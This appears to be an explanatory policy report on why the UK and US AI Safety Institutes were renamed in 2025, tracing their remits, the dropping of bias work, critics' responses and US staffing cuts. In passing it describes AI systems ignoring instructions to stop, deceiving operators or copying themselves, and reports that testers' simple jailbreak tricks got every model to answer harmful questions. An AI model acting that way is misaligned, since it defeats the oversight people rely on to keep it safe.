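# The Renaming of the UK and US AI Safety Institutes in 2025

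## The two institutes before 2025 and what "safety" covered in their work

In November 2023 Britain and the United States each set up a government body called an AI Safety Institute to test the most advanced AI models. On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its body the AI Security Institute, keeping the initials AISI. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department re-established the American one as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

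The UK institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The US center, as this report calls the American body under all three of its names, belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that sets the country's weights and measures. Judging whether their work changed with their names requires knowing what they did before the renamings. In both countries, "safety" then covered issues ranging from chemical weapons to discrimination.

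### Five terms

*Safety*, in its widest sense, is freedom from unacceptable harm, whatever the cause. A car is safe if the brakes work, the seat belts hold and the driver is awake. *Security* is protection against people who intend harm, such as a car's door locks and alarm, and "national security" extends this to a whole state and its population. *Misuse* is harm that a person does by using a system for a harmful purpose, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write convincing emails that pretend to come from the victim's bank. In this example, the chatbot does what its user wants and does not malfunction.

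*Loss of control* is harm that arises because an AI system acts outside the oversight of the people responsible for it. It can happen without anyone intending harm, as when an AI assistant goes on deleting emails after its owner has told it to stop. *Alignment* is the degree to which a system's behaviour and goals match what its developers or users intend. A satnav that sends a lorry down a footpath because the footpath is shorter is badly aligned with its driver. UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* explained misalignment in much the same way, as a model doing things that humans did not intend. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but much of it is no more serious than the satnav's mistake.

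Scholars disagree about where AI safety ends and AI security begins, but *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government paper that founded the institute, gave working definitions of both. It defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI. The harms could be deliberate or accidental, and physical, psychological, social or economic, and they could affect one person or the whole world. It defined AI security much more narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt, damage or steal from them. Under these definitions, a terrorist who used a chatbot to plan an attack was a safety problem and a hacker who stole the chatbot's code was a security problem, although in ordinary political speech the terrorist would be a security problem too.

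### Britain

The UK institute grew out of a taskforce that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the Technology Secretary announced in April 2023. It began as the Foundation Model Taskforce and became the Frontier AI Taskforce ("frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day), so the body had already changed its name before 2025 (Center for AI Safety, *National Institutions for AI Safety*). Sunak announced a permanent successor on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter from the then Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, to a House of Lords committee. The founding paper followed on 2 November, during the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

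The Taskforce's researchers became the core of the new institute, and its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, stayed on. The institute kept the Taskforce's work on risk, while the Taskforce's other jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and building up British AI capability, went to policy staff in DSIT. Donelan gave the institute the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI".

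The institute's funding was fairly secure. The government had put an initial £100 million into the Taskforce and promised to maintain the 2024–25 level of funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) reported 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and hoped for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May there were more than 30, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*. UK AISI says it now has £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff.

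The UK institute was not a regulator, and ministers gave it no power over companies or say in whether they released a model. Its evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold, did not pass or fail models. It also relied on developers for access. Hogarth wrote that nine leading AI companies had agreed around the Bletchley summit to let governments test their next models before and after release, but no law required them to do so. A year on, the institute's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, reported in *Our First Year* that it had evaluated 16 models, and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had cooperated. They added that the tests were not safety certificates. Outsiders had to take a fair amount on trust, because many of the results contained sensitive material and the institute could not publish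 them all.

As for what to test, the founding paper set out four areas:

- dual-use capabilities, meaning skills that serve an honest user and a malicious one alike, such as help with cybercrime, biology, chemistry, disinformation campaigns or getting hold of weapons
- societal impacts
- the safety and security of the systems themselves, including how easily a determined person could break their safeguards
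- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when humans try to intervene

The British institute's original remit explicitly included bias. The entry on societal impacts covered biased outputs and reasoning, systemic discrimination, psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, and effects on democracy and trust in institutions. The government expected to do some of this testing after release, from usage data and incident reports. It also mentioned possible research projects, including techniques for finding bias in training data and ways to stop personalised assistants from trapping people in filter bubbles.

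Bias soon lost its prominence. Three months later, Hogarth described the work on societal impacts as covering how interacting with AI systems affects people and what tasks they use them for, and did not mention bias. By then the institute had narrowed its agenda after talking to industry and academia. It planned to focus its pre-release testing on "the areas where we add most value", according to UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. In October 2024, UK AISI's examples of societal impact were the manipulation of people's beliefs and whether advice from AI is safe and beneficial. A short list of priorities is weak evidence of what a few dozen researchers work on, and none of these documents announced that work on bias had stopped. Still, the word "bias" had dropped out of such summaries about a year before the government renamed the institute.

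Ministers argued in the founding paper that only governments could run national-security evaluations, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge, and they promised to draw on the defence and intelligence community. By February 2024 Hogarth had narrowed the work on misuse to chemical and biological capabilities and offensive cyber capabilities, because he considered the potential harm there largest.

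UK AISI published its first results in May 2024, covering five language models already in public use. For chemistry and biology, its staff worked with experts to write more than 600 private questions. They compared the models' answers with those of people with PhDs or relevant work experience, who could search the web and had up to an hour per question. Most of the models did about as well as the people. To test cyber skills, the staff used capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver has to get past an obstacle to find a hidden string of text. The best models solved more than half of one set written for high-school students but struggled with a set for university students. AI systems have since far exceeded these scores, but the choice of subjects helps show what "safety" covered in the institute's work. At the time, it was already working with government national-security experts on the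 next round of cyber tests.

The same exercise covered loss of control and safeguards. Staff gave models software tasks to carry out without human oversight. The models completed some short tasks but none that would take a human expert many hours. Staff also tried simple tricks to get around the models' refusals. Every model they attacked answered almost every harmful question at least once in five attempts.

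### The United States

The US center began with an executive order, a presidential instruction to federal agencies that a later president can revoke. Joe Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and the Federal Register published it as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). In the opening paragraph, Biden warned of fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, displaced workers, stifled competition and risks to national security. Two of the order's eight guiding principles were that AI must be safe and secure and that AI policy must advance equity and civil rights.

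Biden gave NIST many tasks, including writing guidelines for red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws) and creating benchmarks for harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. Two days later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's press release *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) announced a new institute inside NIST to support this work. The institute's first jobs were to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models and for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide places where researchers could test for emerging risks. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's summary from the same day, also lists the mitigation of algorithmic discrimination.

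NIST does not regulate, and neither did its new institute. The order's one compulsory element was the Commerce Department's responsibility. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law about the supply of goods for national defence, to require developers of potential "dual-use foundation models" to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the finished models, and the results of their red-team tests. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The threshold for biological data was a thousand times lower, which shows how concerned the drafters were about biological weapons. The order defined dual-use foundation models by the serious risk they could pose to security, the economy, or public health or safety. It gave three examples of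 such risks. Two were standard national-security dangers, making weapons of mass destruction easier to build and enabling powerful cyberattacks, and the third was a model escaping human control through deception.

In May 2024 the US center published a strategic vision. The U.S. Department of Commerce summarized its two principles as that beneficial AI depends on AI safety, and that AI safety depends on science. The center's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, described the work more concretely in slides she presented in June, which NIST published together with Tabassi's *AI Innovation Lab* (2024). She planned to test frontier models directly, with an "initial focus" on capabilities that could threaten national security, to research how models work internally, and to issue guidance on detecting synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio and video that AI has generated or heavily altered.

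Much of the American work on bias was done elsewhere in NIST, outside the US center. According to Inside Global Tech's *Federal Agencies Continue Implementation of AI Executive Order* (2024), the center released draft guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models in the summer of 2024, while NIST itself finished a guide to generative AI that covered 12 risks, including harmful bias, obscene synthetic content and threats to privacy. The center's own output reflected a narrower idea of safety than NIST's work as a whole.

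The US institute had a consortium of outside members, made up of companies that build or use AI, universities, and civil society groups. It had more than 200 members at its launch in February 2024, according to MeriTalk's *White House Launches First Ever AI Safety Consortium*, and over 280 by June. In *US AI Safety Institute Consortium*, NIST first proposed four working groups, one of them on "Society and Technology". The five groups listed in June dealt with risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. The absence of "Society and Technology" may matter less than its name suggests, since that group was meant to work on standards and on putting NIST's existing risk framework into practice.

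Like the UK institute, the US institute relied on companies' goodwill for access to models. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI under which it would receive their major new models before and after public release. It would then suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with the UK institute, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), but they did lead to tests. UK AISI lists a joint British and American evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

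Biden set the order of priorities that October in his *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He made the US center the government's main point of contact with AI developers for voluntary testing, and told it to build a lasting capacity to assess risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and the autonomy of AI systems. Nuclear risk went to the Department of Energy. He also wanted testing to address discrimination, bias, privacy and freedom of expression, but only "as appropriate". He gave the center 180 days to seek tests of at least two frontier models for capabilities that might threaten national security, but set no such deadline for testing bias.

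On 20 November 2024, the US center launched a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), which it chaired. The other members came from the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency, the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, they were to jointly develop tests and assess risks in nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. The taskforce continued after the center was renamed, and by May 2026 it drew on more than ten agencies.

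The center announced its first guidance on synthetic content the day it launched the taskforce, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States: AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report*. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), the guidance in question, surveys technical methods for showing where digital content came from. Biden's order had asked Commerce to examine watermarks and other labels, ways to detect AI-generated material, and ways to keep generators from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The US center treated all this as safety work, and NIST gave improving AI safety as its reason for inviting outside research on the subject.

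By the end of 2024, the British government planned to put its institute into law, while the US center's future was less secure. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) reported that groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of others were still asking Congress to fund the center and make it permanent, and that President-elect Donald Trump had promised to repeal the order behind it. The policy researcher Dean Ball told Bloomberg Government that NIST had many supporters in both parties. The word "safety" was less popular. Ball had written that November that many Republicans saw the AI safety movement as a progressive cause or as another attempt at censorship by big technology companies. He nonetheless thought a Republican administration would leave more room for focused work on major AI risks than a Democratic one.

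## Britain, February 2025: the AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

Three days before Britain renamed its institute, the American vice-president, JD Vance, told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The summit was a successor to the meeting Rishi Sunak had held at Bletchley Park, and it closed with a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Sixty countries signed, including France, China and India, but Britain and the United States declined, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The signatories promised to make AI more accessible and sustainable, and to develop it in a transparent, safe and trustworthy way.

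The two governments had different reasons for refusing to sign the declaration. A British spokesperson said that the government agreed with much of it but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The Americans reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and references to inclusivity and diversity, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, a briefing from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London body that researches AI's effects on society, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the British government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration.

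Vance's *Remarks* (2025) made four main points: American AI would remain the world's gold standard; too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off; AI must stay free from "ideological bias" and must not become a tool for censorship; and the administration would pursue growth that was good for workers. By ideological bias he meant political slant rather than discrimination against groups. The Spectator's editors opened their transcript of the speech, *Read*, with another line from it, that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

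Vance also said that stopping a predator from preying on a child online was very different from stopping adults from reading an opinion the government considers misinformation. The British government made a similar distinction that Friday, when it gave its institute new work on child sexual abuse and said the institute would not focus on freedom of speech.

### The announcement

Peter Kyle, the Technology Secretary in the Labour government elected the previous July, announced the new name on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of political and military leaders. Two of the four primary texts date from that day: the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and Kyle's speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He explained the change again on 24 February,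 in a letter (2025) to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chaired the Commons science and technology committee, and in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025). He reused whole sentences from one text to the next, so the differences in wording are easy to spot.

The largest addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home office, the ministry responsible for policing. The government's concerns included fraud and child sexual abuse. In Munich, Kyle described attackers who used live deepfakes to pose as bank officials on a video call and stole $25 million. He also said reports of AI-generated child abuse material found by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, had quadrupled in a year. Earlier that month, the government had announced that it would outlaw owning AI tools optimised to make such images. The new team would look for ways to keep abusers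 from using AI at all. Five months later, the institute was still advertising for someone to lead the work, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push*.

The British remit therefore still covered some harmful content, such as AI-generated images of child abuse, which fell under crime. A false but lawful story about a vaccine would have been much harder to include.

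Kyle also announced that the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, to assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of frontier models. This was in keeping with ministers' promise in 2023 that the institute would draw on the defence and intelligence community.

Finally, Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Developers publish open models for anyone to download and run. Kyle praised American companies for taking security risks seriously. After mentioning GPT-2 and ChatGPT, he had cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as the latest example of how suddenly innovation can arrive. His instruction seems to have been largely about Chinese models, though he did not say so. Open models also suited the institute because it had no legal power to demand access,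 and its staff could download them without permission. Kyle said he would share the results only with allies, so the British public would not see them.

### The stated reasons

Kyle argued mainly that the new name described the institute better than the old one. He told Parliament that it reflected the team's "essential remit, and the priorities they have always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in the press release that the institute had focused on security from the start.

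This describes the institute's testing fairly well, but "always" is an overstatement when applied to its remit. Its first published results, in May 2024, covered chemistry, biology, hacking, autonomous software work and the strength of safeguards. But Sunak had said in 2023 that the institute would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones, as The Independent noted in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The founding paper also made societal impacts, including discrimination, one of four areas for testing.

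The government had also replaced its narrow 2023 definition of "security" with the ordinary political one, which covers chemical weapons as well as attacks on AI systems. Much of the institute's "safety" work could now be called "security" work without changing.

Kyle also appealed to public opinion. He said in Munich that the change brought the institute into line with what most people would expect it to be doing. He repeated the point in the letter but not in the written statement, and cited no survey in either the speech or the letter. Birtwistle claimed the opposite, that the narrowing was out of step with what the public "wants and expects", and also gave no figures. It is hard to know what most people expect of a small technical body that few of them have heard of, so the argument lends little support to either side.

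The economic argument was stronger. Kyle said that businesses will use AI only if they can trust it, and that the faster the government keeps the country safe, the faster people can embrace the technology. The press release also linked public confidence to uptake and growth. This is a good reason to have a testing institute, but it gives less support for dropping bias from the institute's work, because people can lose trust in a system that treats them unfairly just as they can in one that helps criminals. Birtwistle pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn public opinion against the technology. Kyle partly conceded the point when he told Onwurah that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere.

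Kyle's remaining reason was that the institute's staff should not make political judgements. He said they were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias or discrimination. "They are not politicians – nor should they be," he said, and argued that as scientists they should study the most serious emerging risks.

The argument is somewhat persuasive where bias means political slant. People don't agree on what a neutral answer about abortion or immigration would be, so a government body that scored chatbots on their answers would soon be in a political fight. The argument is less persuasive for discrimination. A researcher can give a model a thousand identical job applications under different names and count how often it recommends each group, and British equality law already defines unlawful discrimination. The institute had also only ever taken measurements. It measured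 how much models helped with chemistry and left others to decide how much help was too much, which is also a political question, and it could have done the same for discrimination.

### Whether Britain was following Washington

Many observers thought the change was also meant to align Britain with the United States, a reason Kyle did not give. In Fortune's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) wrote that the revised mission seemed to be part of a strategy of falling into step with Trump. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, described a sharp turn away from AI safety and towards American priorities.

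The timing supports them, as does the overlap between Vance's complaints about censorship and Kyle's insistence that his scientists had nothing to do with speech. Nobody in the four texts had accused the institute of policing speech, so it is a little odd that Kyle denied it. There is better evidence of American influence in the government's handling of a planned bill that would have required companies to give the institute their models for testing. The government repeatedly delayed the bill for fear of a backlash from the new administration, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. The delay probably mattered more to the institute than its name did, because it left access to models dependent on companies' goodwill.

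But the theory explains only part of what happened. The institute had dropped bias from summaries of its work about a year earlier, when Sunak was still prime minister and Biden was still president. Britain's stated objection to the Paris declaration was that it didn't address security enough, which is at least consistent with Kyle then renaming the institute. In Munich, Kyle also called the loss of control over advanced AI a catastrophe to be avoided at all costs, which a minister who only wanted to please Vance would have been unlikely to do. No public document settles the matter, but the most plausible account is that the government was already narrowing the institute's work and that American politics affected the timing and wording of the announcement.

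### "Won't change"

In the press release, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". In the same release, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, announced a new team for it, and called the day's news a "reset".

Both statements about the work can be true if the institute was already doing little on bias, and the documents from 2024 suggest it was. The main evidence against this is Meyer's report that the institute had looked at whether AI might manipulate public opinion, or reinforce social biases when used in transport or emergency services, and had invited grant applications on those subjects. So even if its own staff spent little time on bias, the institute had been willing to fund outside research on it.

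Kyle's wording also changed. In the press release, protecting national security and protecting citizens from crime were to "become founding principles" of British policy on AI from that day. Ten days later he told Parliament that they would "continue to be a driving principle". The press release also said that the institute "will not focus" on bias or freedom of speech, while Kyle's written statement said that its work "doesn't centre on" speech or on deciding what counts as bias. The later wording sounds more like a description of current work than a decision about the future, and would leave room for some minor work on those subjects. Not much can be concluded from the softer wording, however, because he used the firmer wording in his letter to Onwurah on the same day.

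Probably, most of the researchers carried on as before while the government withdrew a task it had set the institute in 2023. Kyle was largely right about the institute's work, though his critics were right about its remit. The change in remit matters because outsiders can hold a public body to its remit. If an MP asked after February 2025 why the institute had published so little on discrimination, a minister could answer that the subject was no longer part of its job.

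### Loss of control

Much of the press coverage also reported or implied that the institute had stopped working on the danger of AI systems escaping human control. Meyer wrote that it no longer appeared to be focusing on "AI running amok", and asked Hogarth why. The Independent listed the risk of AI becoming autonomous as part of the institute's existing work, which it contrasted with the new focus on crime and national security. The trade magazine Computing wrote, in *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, that the new body would "look to crime and security".

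This was wrong, and Kyle had contradicted it in his Munich speech. He said his researchers wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He cited a warning in the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. He also said that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic, particularly with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

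The journalists had an excuse, because anyone who read only the government's press release would have come to much the same conclusion. The release did not mention loss of control, and its examples were weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse. Meyer's article went online at 12:01 a.m. London time on the day of the speech, so he was almost certainly working from the government's advance material.

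Kyle repeated the warning about the models themselves in his letter to Onwurah and in the written statement, where he added that the institute would be critical to dealing with such risks. He did not repeat "catastrophic" or mention AGI in either, but three of the four texts include the risk. The government maintained this position in December 2025, when a junior minister, Narayan (2025), said in the written answer to Parliament *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute's role was to build evidence on such risks.

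The institute kept loss of control in its remit, which made the new name less accurate than Kyle claimed, because an AI system can escape control without anyone intending harm. The old name clearly covered this problem. Kyle made it fit the new one by presenting it as a future security risk.

### The critics and the replies

The Ada Lovelace Institute made the fullest case against the change. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes at length a statement by Birtwistle, who said the government seemed to be "pivoting away from ‘safety’ towards ‘national security’" and that its best-known AI body might now be dealing only with "a far narrower set of concerns". He accepted that national security was an essential duty and called fast action on criminal misuse laudable. But he objected that somebody still had to study what AI does to inequality, jobs and the environment,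 and that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the institute's scope without saying who would take it on. Like Kyle, he cited the International AI Safety Report, but for its finding that AI systems can amplify social and political biases and cause concrete harm.

Fortune asked the government who would now monitor bias, but had received no answer by the time of publication. Ten days later, Kyle told Onwurah that bias and freedom of speech were matters for other parts of his department. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of tackling bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which covers methods for checking that AI systems are trustworthy and do what their makers claim.

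The Fairness Innovation Challenge was a single grant competition that the department launched in 2023 to fund new ways of finding and reducing bias in AI systems. It gave out a little over £465,000, according to the UK government's summary of its findings, *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025). That is less than one per cent of what the UK institute says it has to spend in a year. The work was useful, and one of its lessons was that organisations need demographic data to detect bias but run into practical difficulties using it. But the competition was already running before the renaming, so it could not take over a job that the institute was giving up, and it offered nothing like the institute's access to frontier models before their release. Kyle's reply shows that his department was still interested in bias, but not that anyone in government would be testing the most capable models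 for it.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, was more worried about misinformation. After the Paris summit, its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, had argued in Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) for bolder government action against AI-generated falsehoods, saying that technology companies would otherwise decide for themselves how to define, label and handle misleading material. The Independent reported that he called the renaming "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations" and said the government risked letting the biggest internet platforms decide what data goes into AI models if it turned away from the question.

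Kyle never really answered this. He did not use the word "misinformation" in any of the four texts and spoke only of freedom of speech, which is much the same issue as seen by someone worried about censorship. Neither of the programmes he named to Onwurah is mainly about false information. He did promise to protect Britain from people who would use AI against its "institutions, democratic values, and way of life". That might well cover a foreign government's disinformation campaign, but probably not domestic falsehoods with no hostile state behind them.

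Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, raised different concerns about the change and did not ask the institute to put bias back on its list. In her statement, Khlaaf (2025) took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence and national security. She considered such use dangerous in itself, because frontier models have inherent weaknesses that attackers can exploit and because adversaries may be able to extract sensitive training data. She welcomed signs that the institute might investigate these risks, but feared that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security would lead to the systems being declared safe before they were ready. Drawing on her wider argument about safety engineering, she called for independent evaluation of the kind used for safety-critical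 systems, insulated from partnerships with industry.

Some of this went beyond what Kyle had announced. He said the laboratory would help assess what models could do in science, and said nothing in the four texts about approving them for military use. The institute had also said in 2024 that its tests were not safety certificates, though a minister or a general could still treat them as certificates. Kyle's assurance that testing was neither "a barrier to market access" nor "a blocker to innovation" was unlikely to reassure people who thought testing should sometimes restrict both.

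Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours lighter regulation, thought the government had changed too little. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), she complained that it was committing further to "narrow AI risk". She wanted an "AI Solutions Institute" that would spread good practice in using AI. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cared less about the name. "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on," he said in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*.

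Interpretations of the change have continued to differ. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI policies, says the new name reflects a "broader mandate" covering both safety and security. This is the opposite of Birtwistle's interpretation and is hard to reconcile with the press release, although the institute did gain work on crime. In the House of Lords in March 2026, the Liberal Democrat Earl Russell said the government had "conspicuously rebranded" the institute while shifting its language from safety to growth, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes debates. He asked why ministers were so reluctant to put safety duties into a proper AI bill if safety was genuinely protected.

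### The Anthropic agreement

Kyle announced an agreement the same day with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. He and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed it on 13 February. Under the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides would explore how AI could help people find government information and services online. They also hoped to work together on scientific research, the supply chain for advanced AI and support for start-ups. The agreement was voluntary and not legally binding, and it did not commit the government to buying anything.

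Critics disliked the combination. The Stack's *UK.gov takes a sharp right on AI governance* presented the two announcements as a single turn away from worrying about bias and towards the United States and Anthropic. It also pointed out that the institute had tested Claude before its release only a few months earlier. The government now proposed to work with a company whose products it was also supposed to examine. Khlaaf did not mention Anthropic in her statement, but she wanted evaluation to be insulated from this kind of closeness.

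A new Sovereign AI unit ran the partnership and the institute ran the tests, but both answered to Kyle's department. The memorandum also covered the institute's research with Anthropic on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, alongside the plans for public services. None of this shows that the institute tested Claude leniently, and its later work includes some blunt findings about Anthropic's models. The conflict of interest was structural, and it grew when the department later chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website.

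The partnership also did not guarantee that the institute could test models before their release. In September 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model without first giving it to the institute to test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

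## United States, June 2025: the AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The US institute kept "safety" in its name for three and a half months longer than its British counterpart. For some of that time, its staff had reason to worry about losing their jobs.

### January to May 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Trump gave no reason specific to AI, and the document's opening paragraphs were about diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation.

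The repeal ended the only compulsory part of Biden's scheme, developers' duty to report to the government on their most powerful models. It did not abolish the center, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*. It also left in place the October 2024 memorandum that set out the center's testing role, though Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

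The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, then left on 5 February, about a year after her appointment, according to Insurance Journal (2025). NIST had no permanent director at the time because Laurie Locascio had stepped down at the start of the year.

Two days later, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) reported that the administration had cancelled the center's trips to the summit where Vance was to speak. The administration had also cancelled plans for other Commerce and Homeland Security officials to attend, so this was not necessarily a snub to the center specifically. The White House sent two of its own science and technology advisers instead.

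The threat to the staff was more serious. On 19 February, Axios' *NIST prepares to cut AI Safety Institute, CHIPS staff* (2025) reported that NIST was about to dismiss 497 of its roughly 3,400 employees. All 497 were probationary, which usually means in their first year or two in a job. The AI Safety Institute was so new that most of its staff were on probation, and Axios described it as "gutted". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025), published the same day, reported that some employees had been told they would lose their jobs, but that officials had not yet decided how many would go.

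In a follow-up, Axios left open whether the administration was targeting AI safety or only the staff who were easiest to fire. The second explanation fits the evidence better. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, was dismissing probationary staff across the government, and the plans for NIST would also have removed more than half of the people distributing subsidies to chipmakers.

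NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees on 3 March, 42 of them hired under the chip-subsidy law, according to Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025). None were technical staff. Axios (2025) reported that the center had so far escaped the dismissals because members of Congress had objected, the technology industry broadly supported it and its staff had technical expertise. It also emerged that Musk's AI company, xAI, had signed a testing agreement with the center under Biden that neither side had announced. The center had kept working in the meantime. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, it said the center had tested the model beforehand.

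### How "safety" dropped out of the name

Members of both parties had already backed renaming the institute when Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, said in February 2025 that he would reintroduce a bill to call it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. In March, NIST removed references to "AI safety" from its agreement with the members of the institute's consortium.

The new name nearly kept the word "safety". On 29 May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* cited two people familiar with the plan. One of them had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the center largely the same responsibilities as the institute, including work with other countries. Five days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

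Nobody has publicly explained what happened in those five days, who changed the name, or whether "Safety and Leadership" was a settled choice or one of several candidates. The draft release is not public either, so outsiders cannot check whether the tasks changed along with the name. Still, the report makes it less likely that the administration had spent months planning to remove the word "safety".

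Lutnick gave the best evidence of a motive on 3 June, at an awards dinner for the AI industry in Washington. "AI safety is sort of an opinion-based model", he told the guests, according to The Georgetown Dish's *Washington Dresses Up for AI*, whereas Commerce was "the standards department". He wanted the center to copy NIST's success with cybersecurity, where companies around the world follow its voluntary guidance. He had made the same case for a "light-touch model" at his confirmation hearing in January, while praising NIST's scientists, so his preference for standards predated the new name.

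Safety is partly a matter of opinion, because people disagree about how much risk is acceptable and which harms count, and measurement can't settle those disagreements. The same is true of security. Someone has to decide how hard a system must be to break into before it counts as secure, and NIST's cybersecurity standards involve many such judgements. Lutnick was asking for standards, but the institute already considered them part of its job and had tried to make safety less a matter of opinion. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* listed the lack of standardised metrics and underdeveloped testing methods among the problems the institute set out to fix.

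Lutnick himself talked about safety. At the dinner, he imagined that a company could ask whether someone had checked a model and be told "this is a safe model".

### The six tasks

Washington AI Network, which hosted the dinner, wrote in *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) that Trump was closing the old institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce's official *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) instead described a reform, and the center stayed inside NIST. The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the old name. Lutnick called the center industry's "primary point of contact" within the government, but Biden had already given the institute almost exactly that role in October 2024. Lutnick then listed six tasks for the center.

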